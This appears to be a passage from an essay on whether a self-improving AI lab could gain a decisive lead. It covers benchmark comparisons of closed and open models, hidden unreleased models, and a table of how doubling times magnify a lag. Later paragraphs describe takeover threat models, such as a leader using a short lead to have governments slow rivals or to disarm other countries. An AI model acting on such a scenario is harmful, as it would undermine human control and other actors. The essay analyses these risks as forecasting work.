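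These figures depend on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn that each benchmark suits a particular period, and that using one set of them for all models is a mistake. If a test becomes too easy, the leader and the follower will both score near the maximum, however different they really are. A rival also can't learn everything from a model's weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a competitor can use such a model straight away but can't learn from it exactly how to make the next one.

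The leaders may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. In one public sign of the difference, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open for more than 150 years. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a rival that matches it three months after the release is nine months behind.

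Some people in the industry want to keep future models inside the companies permanently. Outsiders then couldn't distil the models, because they couldn't query them, or try to match results they had never seen. But employees would still change jobs, and researchers could still make the same discoveries independently. Mills reported strong hidden models at two companies, so secrecy could leave the public and open-weight developers far behind without putting either company far ahead of the other.

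On ordinary competition, the evidence from 2026 fits Hanson's expectation better than Yudkowsky's. Designs have converged, ideas have spread, and no company has a public lead of more than a few months over all its competitors. The models that might start a takeoff belong to large companies that watch each other closely, not to an unknown team in a basement.

### The same lag at a higher speed

A lag of a few months is small only at the pace AI has been improving. If the leader's ability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). Mozilla puts *L* at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. That advantage is too small for anyone to take over the world, but it would be much larger if a self-improving AI doubled its ability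 much faster while the lag stayed the same.

| Time in which the leader doubles | Lead with a 1-month lag | Lead with a 3-month lag | Lead with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 times | 90 times | 8,200 times |
| 1 week | 20 times | 8,200 times | 67 million times |

Hanson's own forecast for the next growth mode includes a doubling time of two weeks. At that rate, a follower three months behind would be at a ninetieth of the leader's level. European foragers were in a somewhat similar position. They could have copied the farmers, but the farmers multiplied before most foragers did so.

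The table assumes that copying would take as long as it does now. But rivals would have fast machines too, as Hanson said at Jane Street, and could use them to work out what the leader had done. If copying sped up as much as improvement did, the ratio would stay at 1.74. Some parts of copying, such as writing code and analysing published results, would speed up this much. Obtaining chips, training a model on them, and hiring people who know the method would speed up less or not at all, because they take weeks or months and depend little on how quickly anyone thinks. The leader would face some of these delays too, unless it could keep improving through better software alone.

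The size of the initial lag therefore matters a lot. With a one-week doubling time, a company one month ahead would have a twentyfold lead, but one three days ahead would be only about a third better than its rival. Several companies might start improving themselves at nearly the same time, and none would have much of an advantage. The close scores of the three leading companies make this plausible, but those scores are for released models, and nobody outside the companies has measured the gap between the unreleased ones.

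The leader might also use a short lead to stop its rivals. Hanson mentioned that a leading project could try to get governments to slow its competitors down, and Shulman imagined a country that quickly disarmed the others once it had a large enough workforce of copied minds. In either case, the leader would only need to become strong enough to stop its rivals before they caught up, without first outgrowing the whole world.

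An early sign of such a process would be the leaders pulling away. So far, public figures show the gap narrowing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They probably won't catch up that soon, because the gap widens again whenever a closed laboratory releases a better model, and a follower that learns from the leader's answers has less to copy as it gets closer. AI already does some of the research used to improve AI, so weak self-improvement may have begun without producing a runaway leader. But if a company did begin to pull away, its unreleased models would show it first.
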